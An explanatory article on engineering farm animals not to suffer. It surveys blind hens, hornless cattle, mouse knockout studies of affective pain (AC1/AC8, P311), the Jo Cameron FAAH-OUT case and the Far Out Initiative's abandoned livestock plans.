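# Engineering farm animals not to suffer, and what it suggests about redesigning humans

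## What does it mean to engineer an animal not to suffer?

Animal disenhancement means removing or reducing one of an animal's capacities, such as sight, horn growth or the ability to mind pain, by breeding, gene editing or other means. The stated aim is usually to improve the animal's welfare. Most of the debate concerns farm animals. How badly a farm animal suffers depends partly on the farm and partly on what the animal can see, what she wants to do and what hurts her. Since the 1980s, a fairly small number of scientists and philosophers have proposed changing the animals rather than the barns and cages they live in. Blind chickens and hornless cattle already exist, but most of the other changes have only been proposed or tested in mice.

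### Conditions on intensive farms

Shriver and McConnachie (2018), in *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare*, use the term "intensive confinement" for conditions where crowding or lack of space severely restricts an animal's natural behaviour for an extended period. Tens of billions of birds and mammals live like this for at least part of their lives. Some of the harm is frustration, because the housing stops the animals from doing things they want to do. Close quarters can also make aggression and disease worse. Farmers also dehorn cattle and dock their tails, castrate pigs and trim the beaks of poultry, often without painkillers, and the pain often becomes chronic.

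Many of these operations exist to limit the damage that confined animals do, and beak trimming is the clearest example. Crowded hens peck at one another's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. *Poultry Breeds*, a guide from the USDA's National Agricultural Library, lists cannibalism and aggression among the major stressors in poultry. The routine precaution is to cut off a third to a half of each bird's beak. Farmers have also traditionally kept hens and turkeys in very dim light to reduce pecking (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011, *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*), which already partly deprives the birds of the use of their eyes.

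Giving laying hens more room solves only part of the welfare problem. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) explains that caged hens can hardly move, while hens in large flocks, in barns or with outdoor runs, have more space and better facilities but may suffer severe feather-pecking and cannibalism. Changes to breeding, feed and housing have reduced these problems without ending them. A 2011 review cited in the paper found no housing system ideal for hens, partly because richer surroundings also give the birds more chances to hurt each other. "Enriched" cages, with perches, a nest and somewhere to dust-bathe, keep deaths low but still confine the birds. So at least for hens, the case for changing the bird doesn't rest only on farmers' reluctance to spend money.

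### Four kinds of change

The word "disenhancement" covers alterations that all take something away from an animal but otherwise have little in common. They differ in what the animal loses and in how the loss is supposed to make her life better, though the second difference is easier to overlook.

The mildest alterations remove a body part, such as the horns of a calf that would otherwise be dehorned. Her senses and feelings stay the same, and she benefits only by being spared the operation, so a herd that nobody meant to dehorn would gain nothing. Shriver and McConnachie mention a possible equivalent for poultry. In 2015, researchers induced chicken embryos to grow short, blunt beaks, similar in shape to trimmed ones. In their chapter *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze oppose disenhancement in general but treat bodily changes like these as less troubling, though they note a continuing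 debate about whether horns matter to cattle.

Taking away a sense reduces suffering only indirectly. The hope is that blind hens move around and interact less, and therefore peck each other less. If that is right, a blind hen benefits mostly because her flockmates are also blind, and one blind hen among sighted ones would presumably be worse off than before.

Proposals to remove pain itself distinguish its sensory side, which is its location, intensity and quality, from its affective side, which is its unpleasantness, or how much one minds it. The usual proposal is to remove the affective side and keep the sensory side, so that the animal still notices an injured leg and can protect it. More ambitious versions would remove other kinds of distress too. Monsó and Hintze imagine a pig that cannot feel fear, anger, boredom, grief or any other unpleasant feeling. These changes would leave the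 injury and the narrow crate as they were and alter only the animal's experience of them. Schultz-Bergin's *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* (2014) warns against treating the removal of pain like the removal of sight, where any reduction in suffering is a side effect. Its reason is that pain evolved to serve a function for the animal that feels it.

The most extreme option is to remove consciousness altogether. An organism with no experience cannot suffer, but it cannot enjoy anything either, and it is doubtful that its welfare has improved. It is more accurate to say that something incapable of suffering has taken the place of an animal that would have suffered. Whether that is a benefit, and to whom, is harder to answer than it is for a hornless calf.

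Some changes are hard to classify. Few people would call disease resistance, a major aim of livestock gene editing, a disenhancement, because it removes a vulnerability. Breeding for a calm temperament is less clear. Farmers have reshaped their animals by selective breeding for thousands of years, and a placid animal has arguably lost something its wilder ancestors had. In a set of lecture slides, *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, Paul Thompson, a philosopher of agriculture at Michigan State University, lists selection for temperament as a possible extension of the problem. He defines "blind chicken strategies" broadly enough to include any use of genetics that dulls a bird's senses, eliminates a behavioural drive or alters behaviour typical of the species, so long as the purpose is to relieve stress in intensive housing.

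The vocabulary is also loaded. "Disenhancement" implies that the change is a loss before anyone has argued that it is one. Shriver and McConnachie, who favour the research, use the more positive term "welfare-enhanced animals", and include animals that other authors would call disenhanced.

### Dumbing down and building up

Thompson named the subject in a 2008 article on nanotechnology and distinguished two approaches to it, a division that later writers have kept. As Schultz-Bergin explains it, the "dumb down" approach starts with a complete animal and removes or disables some capacity through selective breeding, genetic engineering or tiny mechanical devices that act on its cells. The "build up" approach starts with cells and basic genetic material and assembles something that yields meat. Cultured meat is the standard example. The product may be alive in a limited sense, but it is unlikely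 ever to have a mind.

Blind hens, hornless cattle and pigs that don't mind pain are all examples of dumbing down. So is the "animal microcephalic lump" (some authors write "microencephalic"), a hypothetical organism that grows like a normal farm animal but has no higher brain function, feelings, awareness or behaviour. Later authors usually cite Gavrell Ortiz's *Beyond Welfare* (2004) for the idea. The philosopher Gary Comstock described a similar creature in 1992, a "chicken" without eyes, ears, nerve endings or any awareness.

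Nobody is proposing to farm such things soon, and Monsó and Hintze suspect that disgust would keep them from ever being profitable. They are useful in argument because they can be compared with cultured meat. The lump and a slab of cultured meat are both living tissue, and neither has any experience, so neither can feel pain. On a welfare-only view, which holds that how well the affected beings fare is all that matters morally in how we treat animals, it is hard to see any moral difference between them. Yet people generally find cultured meat a little off-putting and the lump appalling. Either that reaction is a mistake, or it matters that somebody started from an animal and took away everything that would have made it one.

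A defender of the welfare-only view can reply that the lump is so unfamiliar that reactions to it are poor evidence. People may be picturing a mutilated chicken that could still be in distress, even though the example stipulates that there is no chicken. This reply works less well for the blind hen, who is a real bird with a life of her own. Most people object to breeding her too.

### From a blind mutant to gene editing

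The first blind hens resulted from an accidental mutation known as *rc*. OMIA's *Blindness in Gallus gallus (chicken)* (2005), an entry in a database of inherited conditions in animals, lists a description of it from 1980. Five years later, the poultry scientists Ahmed Ali and Kimberly Cheng compared blind hens with sighted ones and thought the blind birds might have a commercial future. The abstract of Ali's related thesis, *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens*, reports that the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs over two months. The idea influenced philosophers instead of the industry, and almost thirty years later Sandøe and colleagues could find no commercial breeder that had taken it up.

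Philosophers had by then begun to argue about genetic engineering more generally. In 1995 Bernard Rollin, an American philosopher who wrote widely on the treatment of animals, proposed a rule he called the principle of conservation of welfare. The rule, quoted in Shriver (2020), *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, is that animals engineered for human use should be no worse off, in terms of suffering, than the parent stock. Rollin cared about an animal's *telos*, by which he meant the genetically based needs and interests that make up its way of life, but he held that engineers may change it provided that the animal's welfare doesn't suffer. The blind hens entered the ethical literature in 1999, in a paper by Peter Sandøe and three co-authors on the ethics of breeding farm animals.

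Thompson presented the case to a wider audience in a US radio interview in December 2001, which the slides reproduce. Thompson said that blind chickens mind crowding less than sighted ones, so anyone who cares only about each bird's welfare should prefer them. But "almost everybody that you ask" finds the idea horrendous, which Thompson called "a real philosophical conundrum". The 2008 article developed the idea and drew a series of replies in *NanoEthics*, including several attempts to show that the common reaction is right.

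In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver moved the discussion from eyesight to pain, arguing that farms should replace their livestock with animals engineered to lack affective pain. His evidence came from knockout mice, in which researchers have disabled a chosen gene. Unlike blind hens, which were found by chance, and microcephalic lumps, which were science fiction, Shriver claimed that his proposal was feasible, because it involved a specific change to one brain system that researchers had already made in mice. Schultz-Bergin pointed out in 2014 that nobody had yet tried it in a pig, a cow or a chicken, and that many animals might fare badly before the first success.

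The tools improved quickly after that. Gene editing uses enzymes that cut DNA at a sequence the researcher picks, and newer methods such as CRISPR appear to work in any species. Shriver and McConnachie's survey of the decade includes hornless cattle in 2016, as well as cattle, pigs and chickens that better resist particular diseases or are less likely to pass them on. As of early 2018, Shriver and McConnachie knew of no animal engineered for better welfare in commercial farming. Regulators have let some engineered animals into the food supply. Friends of the Earth (2026), a campaign group that opposes the technology, counts three US approvals since 2020.

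### Changing the animal or changing the farm

All of these proposals respond to a poor fit between a being and its conditions, which can be fixed by changing either one. For example, a hen in a bare cage has an urge to dust-bathe but no dust. To stop her from wanting something she can't have, the farmer could supply dust, or a breeder could in principle remove the urge.

Whether the two remedies are equally good depends in part on what welfare is. Thompson's slides present the disagreement as a thesis and an antithesis. According to the thesis, a need matters only so far as the animal experiences it, so an unmet drive that a hen never feels does not make her life worse. According to the antithesis, the drives and abilities typical of a species are part of living well for its members, so a hen without them is worse off than other hens even if she never notices. Someone who accepts the thesis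 has no reason, for the hen's sake, to prefer giving her dust to deleting her drive to bathe in it, but they might still prefer it for other reasons, such as cost or the risk that the deletion goes wrong.

Whether a change counts as better or worse also depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. Compared with the existing bare cage, both remedies look like improvements. Monsó and Hintze agree that farms full of disenhanced animals would be better than today's farms, but they still oppose creating such animals, because the animals would be worse off than they could be in better surroundings. Sandøe and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the welfare-only view, similarly say that breeding blind hens could be better than keeping the present system and still be the wrong choice, if it stood in the way of something better. But they add that the better system has to be likely, not just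 possible.

The same choice arises for people, who also live in conditions that suit them badly. A sufficiently powerful helper could make them happier by improving their circumstances or by changing what they want and feel. In a teaching case from the Online Ethics Center, a philosophy student named Jonathan first considers altering chickens, pigs and cattle, then wonders how such alterations might one day apply to humans.

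## Can suffering be removed by changing genes?

Shriver's plan to stock farms with animals that feel pain without minding it assumes that the unpleasantness of pain is separable from the sensation, and that it depends on genes a breeder could disable without ruining the animal. Evidence from human patients and brain scans gives decent support to the first assumption. The genetic evidence comes from a few strains of mice, and there seem to be no comparable results from pigs, cattle or chickens. A Scottish woman who reports almost no pain, fear or grief has also raised hopes. A small company planned to copy her mutations into livestock but abandoned the plan in May 2026.

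### Feeling pain and minding it

Patients on morphine often report that they still feel their pain but mind it less. Shriver (2009) argues in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* that suffering must lie mostly in minding the pain, because morphine prevents suffering even though the sensation remains.

The best-known evidence that the brain handles the intensity and unpleasantness of pain separately comes from hypnosis. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, Rainville and colleagues (1997) scanned the brains of highly hypnotisable volunteers who were holding a hand in water. The water was either neutral, at 35°C, or painfully hot, at 47°C, according to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Hypnosis and pain research*. The experimenters suggested that the pain was more or less unpleasant, without changing how intense it felt. This changed activity in the anterior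 cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain, towards the front, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps sensations onto the body. When the same group suggested stronger or weaker pain instead, in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, activity in the somatosensory cortex did change. The two results are more convincing together, because either alone might only have meant that one region responds more readily to hypnosis.

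Brain damage is better evidence than scans of whether a feeling depends on certain brain activity, because scans show only that the two occur together. Shriver cites patients with damage to the anterior cingulate who still felt pain but no longer found it unpleasant. Conversely, a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex had an unpleasant feeling but couldn't locate or describe it.

People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but are indifferent to it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about thirty. The first reported patient, in 1928, could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but ignored painful stimuli and self-mutilated. This casts doubt on the livestock proposal, which assumes that an animal who notices an injury will protect it even if it doesn't bother her.

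Studies of patients with brain damage also haven't identified a single place in the brain where the unpleasantness of pain arises. In asymbolia, the damage usually lies around the parietal lobe and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Patient H.M. lost most of both amygdalae to epilepsy surgery and afterwards didn't find even the hottest test stimulus painful, a change that *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* attributes to the missing amygdala. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who still had emotional awareness of pain despite extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides. One case can't overturn the rest of the evidence, but this one makes it risky to assume that silencing the anterior cingulate, or a gene that acts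 mainly there, would abolish suffering.

### Testing whether a rat minds

Rats can't describe their pain, so researchers test whether they avoid a place where they were hurt. In a conditioned place test, researchers give an animal a painful injection in one of two distinctive chambers and later let it roam between them. If it spends less time in the chamber where the injection took effect, that counts as aversion, as *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* explains. Pulling a paw away is weaker evidence, because the spinal cord can produce that movement without much help from the brain.

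Damage to the anterior cingulate seems to stop rats from avoiding places where they were hurt, but leaves their reflex response to pain. *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* measured how long rats injected with formalin, an irritant that inflames the paw, stayed in the chamber where they had felt pain. Rats with only sham surgery cut their time there from about 305 seconds to 184. Rats with cingulate damage went from 316 seconds to 365, a difference small enough to be chance. When Johansen and Fields, whose work Shriver describes, injected an excitatory chemical into the anterior cingulate, rats began to avoid a place where nothing had hurt them. *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* (2019) likewise found that in mice the region handles the unpleasantness of pain but not its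 sensory side.

The cingulate may matter more for lasting pain than for sudden pain. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* cites an experiment in which cingulate damage blocked aversion to formalin but not to electric shock, and calls the region's role in pain "still not clearly defined". Farm animals suffer both kinds of pain. A sow's damaged joints may ache for months, and castration causes sudden pain and then soreness.

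### Mice without AC1 and AC8

The first of Shriver's candidate changes targets pain that persists after an injury. When two connected neurons are repeatedly active together, the connection between them can strengthen, a process called long-term potentiation. Injury can set this off in the anterior cingulate. Calcium flows into the neurons and activates two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, which make cAMP, a messenger molecule that helps strengthen the connections. The hope was that without these enzymes, an injury would still hurt but the pain wouldn't become persistent.

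*Genetic elimination of behavioral sensitization in mice lacking calmodulin-stimulated adenylyl cyclases* (Wei, Qiu and colleagues, 2002) compared normal mice with mice engineered to lack the enzyme AC1, AC8 or both. All four groups reacted alike to brief pain, such as heat on the tail. The researchers then injected the mice's paws with formalin, which causes hours of inflammation, or with another irritant whose effects last for days. A normal mouse licks a formalin-injected paw on and off for up to two hours, but the mice lacking both enzymes licked far less.

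An inflamed paw also becomes so sensitive that a mouse will pull it away from the light touch of a thin filament. In a review from the same laboratory, *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Kim, Descalzi and Zhuo (2010) report that this oversensitivity, known as allodynia, was weaker in mice without AC1, absent in the double knockouts, and unchanged in mice without AC8 alone. A day after inflaming the paws of the double knockouts, the researchers injected their anterior cingulates with forskolin, a chemical that makes cells produce cAMP by other routes, and the mice became oversensitive to touch. This is good evidence that the cingulate was involved, and that the knockouts hadn't simply grown up with brains incapable of allodynia. Shriver says the forskolin completely restored persistent pain behaviour, which goes further than the recovery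 of allodynia that Wei and colleagues report.

None of this shows directly that the mice minded the pain less. Licking and flinching are partly spinal reactions, and Shriver concedes that many researchers prefer place tests for that reason. Even if Shriver's interpretation is right, the change would mostly remove lasting pain. A calf with the same knockout might mind the dehorning itself as much as any other calf, but mind the wound less over the following days.

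The knockouts also may not feel brief pain normally. *Genetic reduction of chronic muscle pain in mice lacking calcium/calmodulin-stimulated adenylyl cyclases* (2006) reports a test in which formalin was injected into a leg muscle instead of the paw. The double knockouts licked and bit the leg less even in the first ten minutes, which researchers treat as the acute phase. The groups were small, with eight or fewer mice where sizes are given.

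Disabling a gene everywhere in the body has effects well beyond pain. Shiers, Elahi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of calcium-sensitive adenylyl cyclase AC1 and AC8 mRNA expression*, found the enzymes AC1 and AC8 in many parts of the mouse brain, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. AC1 also helps to form sensory connections before and after birth. Arakawa, Akkentli and Erzurumlu (2014), in *Region-Specific Disruption of Adenylate Cyclase Type 1 Gene Differentially Affects Somatosensorimotor Behaviors*, explain that mice normally have a grid of cell clusters in the somatosensory cortex, one for each whisker, and that these clusters fail to form in mice without AC1. Nobody knows what the equivalent defect would be in a pig, who explores the world largely with her snout.

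Later drug studies support the link between AC1 and pain. In *A Selective Adenylyl Cyclase 1 Inhibitor Relieves Pain Without Causing Tolerance* (2022), Giacoletti, Price and colleagues relieved pain in mice with a compound that blocks AC1 but not related enzymes. *Inhibition of calcium-stimulated adenylyl cyclase subtype 1 (AC1)* (2024) reports that another AC1 blocker, NB001, has relieved several kinds of lasting pain in animals and proved safe in healthy people. It also describes AC1 knockouts as normal in memory, emotion and movement. So AC1 is a promising target for painkillers. But a painkiller can be useful even if it also dulls pain's warning, whereas Shriver needs a change that removes only the unpleasantness.

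### Mice without P311

The other candidate is P311, a gene that makes a small protein of largely unknown function. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2008), in *Involvement of P311 in the affective, but not in the sensory component*, searched an atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain for genes that are more active in the anterior cingulate than in the somatosensory cortex. P311 had the fourth-largest difference. It is also active in the amygdala, the insula and the thalamus, all of which probably contribute to the unpleasantness of pain.

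Mice lacking P311 responded normally in every test of ordinary pain sensitivity. They reacted as quickly as their normal littermates to a hot plate, heat on the tail and a prodding filament. After a formalin injection, they licked and flinched as much as normal mice for the full hour.

The place test used a box with two main chambers, one with white walls and a smell of vinegar, the other with black walls and a smell of cinnamon. On the first day each mouse explored freely for twenty minutes. On each of the next three days it was shut in one chamber for 35 minutes in the morning, then injected with formalin in the afternoon and immediately shut in the other chamber for 35 minutes. On the fifth day it could roam again. The sixteen normal mice avoided the chamber where they had been in pain, but the sixteen mice without P311 did not.

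To check whether the knockouts had forgotten where the pain happened, the researchers repeated the training with lithium chloride, which makes mice feel ill without hurting them. This time both groups learned to avoid the chamber, so the knockouts could evidently connect a place with a bad experience unless that experience was pain.

This is the most impressive of the experiments Shriver relies on, but a mouse that suffered normally during the injection and formed a weak memory of that suffering would behave in the same way. Sun and colleagues conclude only that P311 matters for the "acquisition or expression" of pain-related avoidance. A memory problem is plausible, since Kim and colleagues describe another knockout mouse, lacking an enzyme called CaMKIV, that reacted normally to pain but remembered much less fear after a painful shock. In other tests, mice without P311 did worse in a water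 maze and at learning food preferences from other mice, neither of which involves pain, and they froze less after fear training. The lithium result makes a general memory problem an unlikely explanation for the missing avoidance, but it doesn't rule out a problem with remembering pain in particular.

Comparing the two knockouts weakens Shriver's case, because the two studies' results depend on different interpretations of paw licking. Mice without AC1 and AC8 licked their paws less after formalin, which Shriver counts as a sign of reduced affective pain. Mice without P311 licked theirs as much as usual, which Sun and colleagues count as a sign of intact sensory pain. Licking can't straightforwardly measure both kinds of pain. If it reflects sensation, the mice without AC1 and AC8 have probably lost some sensation, and if it reflects minding pain, the mice without P311 probably still mind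 it. A defender could reasonably reply that licking reflects both and that place tests should decide, but then the case for removing affective pain depends mostly on the P311 results.

P311 seems to have had less follow-up research than AC1, and experiments on other genes show that the effects are hard to predict. *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* reports that mice lacking one form of CGRP, a signalling molecule involved in pain, still learned to avoid a painfully hot chamber. *Global Gene Knockout of Kcnip3 Enhances Pain Sensitivity and Exacerbates Negative Emotions* reports that rats without the *Kcnip3* gene avoided a chamber paired with formalin more strongly than normal rats did. A breeder who disabled the wrong gene could produce animals that suffer more, and might not realise it without a place-avoidance test like these.

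### Removing pain altogether

Removing pain completely would be technically simpler than removing only its unpleasantness, because some natural mutations already do it. Pain-sensing nerve cells rely on a sodium channel called Nav1.7 to help them fire, and people who inherit two broken copies of its gene, *SCN9A*, feel no pain. Scott Alexander's *Profile: The Far Out Initiative* (2024) mentions a Pakistani family with an *SCN9A* mutation who also have no sense of smell, and an Italian family with a mutation in a different gene who feel little pain and don't sweat.

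Such people get badly hurt. According to Alexander, most of those with the purest forms die in childhood, typically because they fail to notice something like a hand on a hot stove. Those who survive tend to notice pain to some degree without finding it very unpleasant, which is closer to what Shriver has in mind. Alexander points out that it would still be hard to persuade a young child with this condition to leave stoves alone. A parent can at least try, but nobody on a farm with tens of thousands of chickens is going to check each bird for burns and broken toes.

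Shriver and McConnachie describe a way round this that the biologist Kevin Esvelt suggested in 2016. He proposed engineering animals whose pain is normally off but could be switched on by a farmer when they needed it. The idea builds on work by John Wood and colleagues, who found that part of the insensitivity in people and mice without Nav1.7 comes from the body's own opioids, and that drugs blocking those opioids could bring pain back. Presumably the farmer would leave pain on while a young animal learns what to avoid, and turn it off before a mutilation or slaughter.

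The proposal makes more allowance for the protective function of pain than most do, but it relies on the farmer, instead of the animal's nerves, to determine when pain is needed. An animal normally feels pain when she steps on a nail, but here the farmer would have to find out about the nail first. She would also suffer much as before whenever the switch was on, so the benefit depends on keeping it off for most of her life without much harm to her.

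### From mice to pigs, cattle and chickens

Shriver offers fairly little evidence that what works in mice would work in livestock. Zhou-Feng Chen, the senior researcher on the P311 study, told Shriver that the gene probably plays a similar role in all mammals, and Sun and colleagues describe the protein as very similar across species. But similar proteins can have different effects in different brains. In a footnote, Shriver calls this the main unknown and accepts that knockouts don't always carry over from simpler animals to more complex ones. Larger animals also have longer pregnancies, so each failed attempt would take longer than it does in mice.

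Extending Shriver's proposal to chickens would be an even bigger leap. It concerns mammals, with cows and pigs "for starters", but most land animals on intensive farms are birds. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, and it isn't obvious which part of a bird's forebrain, if any, does what the anterior cingulate does. A gene chosen because it is unusually active in the mouse cingulate may have no special connection with pain in a hen.

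Survival is less of a concern for closely confined animals. Chen reported that the P311 knockouts lived without complications in their cages. Shriver considers this a fair model for sows and veal calves in pens so small that they can hardly injure themselves. That may be right, but it means the proposal works best for the animals with the worst housing. A cow who walks to pasture has more ways to hurt herself and more need to protect an injured leg.

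Pain is also only part of what is wrong with life on an intensive farm. In *Knock Out Meat (continued)* (2009), the philosopher Jean Kazez recounts Shriver's worry that people might handle the altered animals more carelessly, even though the animals could still feel fear, depression and anxiety. Kazez thought there was more reason to worry, because the animals would probably still feel some pain too. Kazez also passed on a warning from Temple Grandin, an expert on livestock handling, that some brain operations for pain make patients behave erratically, with some shrieking at a pinprick.

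The mouse experiments also suggest that other kinds of distress would remain. Mice without P311 learned to avoid the place where lithium had made them ill, so they apparently still minded feeling sick. Mice without CaMKIV were less fearful but still felt pain, which suggests that fear and pain depend partly on different molecules. Pain does overlap somewhat with other kinds of distress. Mice without P311 were less fearful than normal mice, and Shriver cites studies in which mother mammals stopped responding to the cries of their young after surgeons removed the anterior cingulate. A suitable genetic change might therefore make a dairy cow less distressed when the farmer takes her calf away, but it could also make her neglect a calf she was allowed to keep.

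None of these experiments tried to measure boredom. A sow who can't turn round for weeks may be bored whether or not her joints hurt. Removing fear, boredom and grief as well as pain would probably take several genetic changes, each with its own side effects.

### Jo Cameron

The case of Jo Cameron caused excitement because she seemed to lack several kinds of suffering at once. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her without naming her. At 66 she had a thumb operation that patients normally find very painful, and afterwards she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. Her hip, replaced a year earlier, was badly worn, but she reported that it had never hurt. She said that eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that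 she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

Her life seems otherwise to have been ordinary. Alexander describes her as a special-needs teacher known for her patience, who has married twice, is on good terms with her children, attends protests and cries at sad films. When her first husband killed himself, she went back to work the day after the funeral. Whether a person who can grieve so little is missing something depends as much on values as on biology.

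She appears to have lost part of the sensory warning along with the unpleasantness, although enthusiasts have tended to describe her as someone with working pain sensors who doesn't find the signals unpleasant. In the tests described in the medical report, her hands and feet were less sensitive than normal to painful heat. She told the researchers that she often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed an injury. She also reported that her wounds healed quickly and left little or no scar, but the examination found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. She had memory lapses too, and often lost words in mid-sentence. Painless arthritis like hers would be a serious drawback in livestock, because a farmer has no reason to check the leg of a cow that doesn't limp.

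Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic differences near each other on chromosome 1. One is a variant of *FAAH*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The variant makes the enzyme less active and is found in about a quarter of all copies of the gene. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters that removes the start of a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*, which makes RNA but probably no protein.

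Cameron's family fits this explanation, though one family is limited evidence. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally. Anandamide levels in Cameron's blood were about 70% higher than in four people tested for comparison, and levels of two related molecules were roughly three times as high.

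Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) later explained, in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, how a deletion outside *FAAH* could affect it. They used CRISPR to cut the same stretch of DNA from one of the two copies of chromosome 1 in human kidney cells, and *FAAH* activity fell by about half. *FAAH-OUT* normally helps to keep *FAAH* switched on. When *FAAH-OUT* is less active, the cell shuts *FAAH* down by attaching chemical tags to its start. The deletion also removes a piece of DNA that boosts *FAAH* directly.

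This is solid evidence that the deletion reduces *FAAH*. It is much less certain that reduced *FAAH* is enough to explain a life without suffering, because Cameron is the only person these papers describe who has both genetic differences and the full condition.

### Why the Far Out Initiative changed its mind

Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023, inspired by Cameron's case and by the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. The company planned two projects. One would have given human adults a reversible treatment to silence *FAAH* and *FAAH-OUT*. The other, the Ananda lines, would have used gene editing to produce livestock with Cameron's resistance to physical and psychological suffering. By the time of Alexander's profile, the human treatment had run into problems, and the company planned to start with animals because editing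 them was legal and practical.

In May 2026 the company ended both projects. The Far Out Initiative's *The Continuation* (2026) explains why in unusually frank terms, but the reasons aren't equally strong and don't all apply to animals.

The company puts most weight on a failed Pfizer drug, PF-04457845, which blocks the *FAAH* enzyme. According to the company, the drug raised anandamide about tenfold in people but gave no meaningful relief from osteoarthritis pain. Huggins and colleagues, who published the trial in 2012, likewise wrote in their title that the drug changed the body's cannabinoids but "fails to induce effective analgesia" in patients with arthritic knees. The anandamide in Cameron's blood was less than twice the normal level, yet her arthritis didn't hurt at all, so anandamide in the blood can't be the whole explanation for her condition.

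All of this was known before 2026. The trial was eleven years old when Sparks founded the company, and Habib and colleagues had cited it in 2019 as a reason to look at *FAAH-OUT* instead. According to Mikaeili and colleagues, no *FAAH* blocker was in clinical use by 2023. One such drug, BIA 10-2474, killed a trial participant in 2016 and put five others in hospital, though researchers later attributed the harm to its effects on other targets in the body.

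The company also now believes that Cameron's condition depends on how she developed. She has had her mutations since conception, so they affected her whole nervous system as it formed, and no treatment given to an adult could reproduce that. This is a plausible hypothesis that would explain why the drug failed, but the drug might equally have failed because anandamide was never what protected her.

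After Cameron's case became known, a Twitter user called the_megabase searched the UK Biobank, a large database of volunteers' genetic and health information, and found a few people with the same pattern of *FAAH* and *FAAH-OUT* mutations but no unusual resistance to pain. This was an informal analysis of a handful of people, and a database could miss someone like Cameron, who went undiagnosed until her sixties. But Alexander notes that most discoveries linking a single gene to a dramatic trait have turned out to be statistical noise. The company now accepts that it should have settled whether the mutations explain Cameron's condition before planning any treatments.

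Two further reasons concern the treatment itself. The company had hoped to deliver its changes with minicircles, small rings of DNA that a doctor could infuse into a patient's blood. It paused that work in April 2024, and Alexander reports that minicircles enter cells inefficiently and would not easily reach the brain. The company also came to think that its approach, if it had worked, would have produced "sedation" instead of flourishing, with a population's emotional responses dampened by drugs.

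These objections are weaker against editing an embryo, which is how anyone would make a line of livestock. The trouble with minicircles doesn't apply, because an edit made in a very early embryo can pass into every cell of the body as it grows. The argument about development favours embryo editing, since an edited calf would grow up with the change just as Cameron did. The failed trial is weaker evidence here because it tested a drug in adults who already had arthritis. The fear of sedation also concerns drugs given to adults, and Cameron, who is talkative and active, hardly seems sedated. An embryo edit could still dull an animal, though, and a breeder would have to test for that.

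Like Cameron, the UK Biobank carriers have had their mutations since conception. If the finding holds up, it also counts against embryo editing, since it would mean that the two mutations aren't enough to produce her condition. Habib and colleagues cite studies in which mice bred without any *FAAH* gene reacted less to heat and inflammation, so a lifelong loss of the enzyme does seem to reduce pain, though it doesn't abolish it. An animal that reacts less to heat may also still suffer.

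The Far Out Initiative limits its harshest verdict to whole-body treatment of adult humans. It gives no separate scientific reason for dropping the livestock project, so the idea of editing Cameron's mutations into a cow embryo is doubtful but not refuted. The company has since turned to brain circuits. It wants to aim ultrasound through windows set into the patient's skull at four small regions that it associates with chronic suffering. The goal is to calm constant distress while keeping the normal response to real threats. One target is a group of neurons that release a molecule called CGRP. Mice without CGRP still avoided a hot chamber as usual, but those neurons may well act through other signals too. Whether or not the treatment helps people with severe depression or chronic pain, it requires skull surgery on each patient, so no one could use it on billions of chickens.

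## Do animals altered to fit their housing fare better?

Nobody seems to have raised a pig or a cow without affective pain, so evidence on whether altered farm animals live better has to come from simpler changes. Researchers have studied two in chickens, blindness and a more peaceful temperament produced by selective breeding. The results for blindness are mixed and depend a good deal on which sighted birds the blind ones were compared with. Breeding hens to survive in shared cages worked much better, although the most often quoted figures probably overstate the effect.

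### The blind hens of 1985

Ali and Cheng followed hens with the *rc* mutation, which were blind from hatch, between 20 and 28 weeks of age, roughly the first two months of laying. According to Ali's thesis, which evidently describes the same experiment, blind and sighted hens lived at two densities, with 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres per bird, and in two flock sizes. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, took 44.1 grams less feed from the trough per bird per day, and gained about as much weight as the sighted ones. They also had better feather cover and less comb damage. Density and flock size affected their performance less, which fits the idea that crowding is hard on hens partly because they can see each other.

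It is less clear that the blind hens were under less stress. The thesis cites "circumstantial evidence" that they were. The experiment measured white blood cells, the stress hormone corticosterone and adrenal gland weight, but according to Sandøe and colleagues, none of the physiological results indicated either higher or lower stress. The case for lower stress therefore depends mostly on the hens' feathers, their combs and their fewer interactions.

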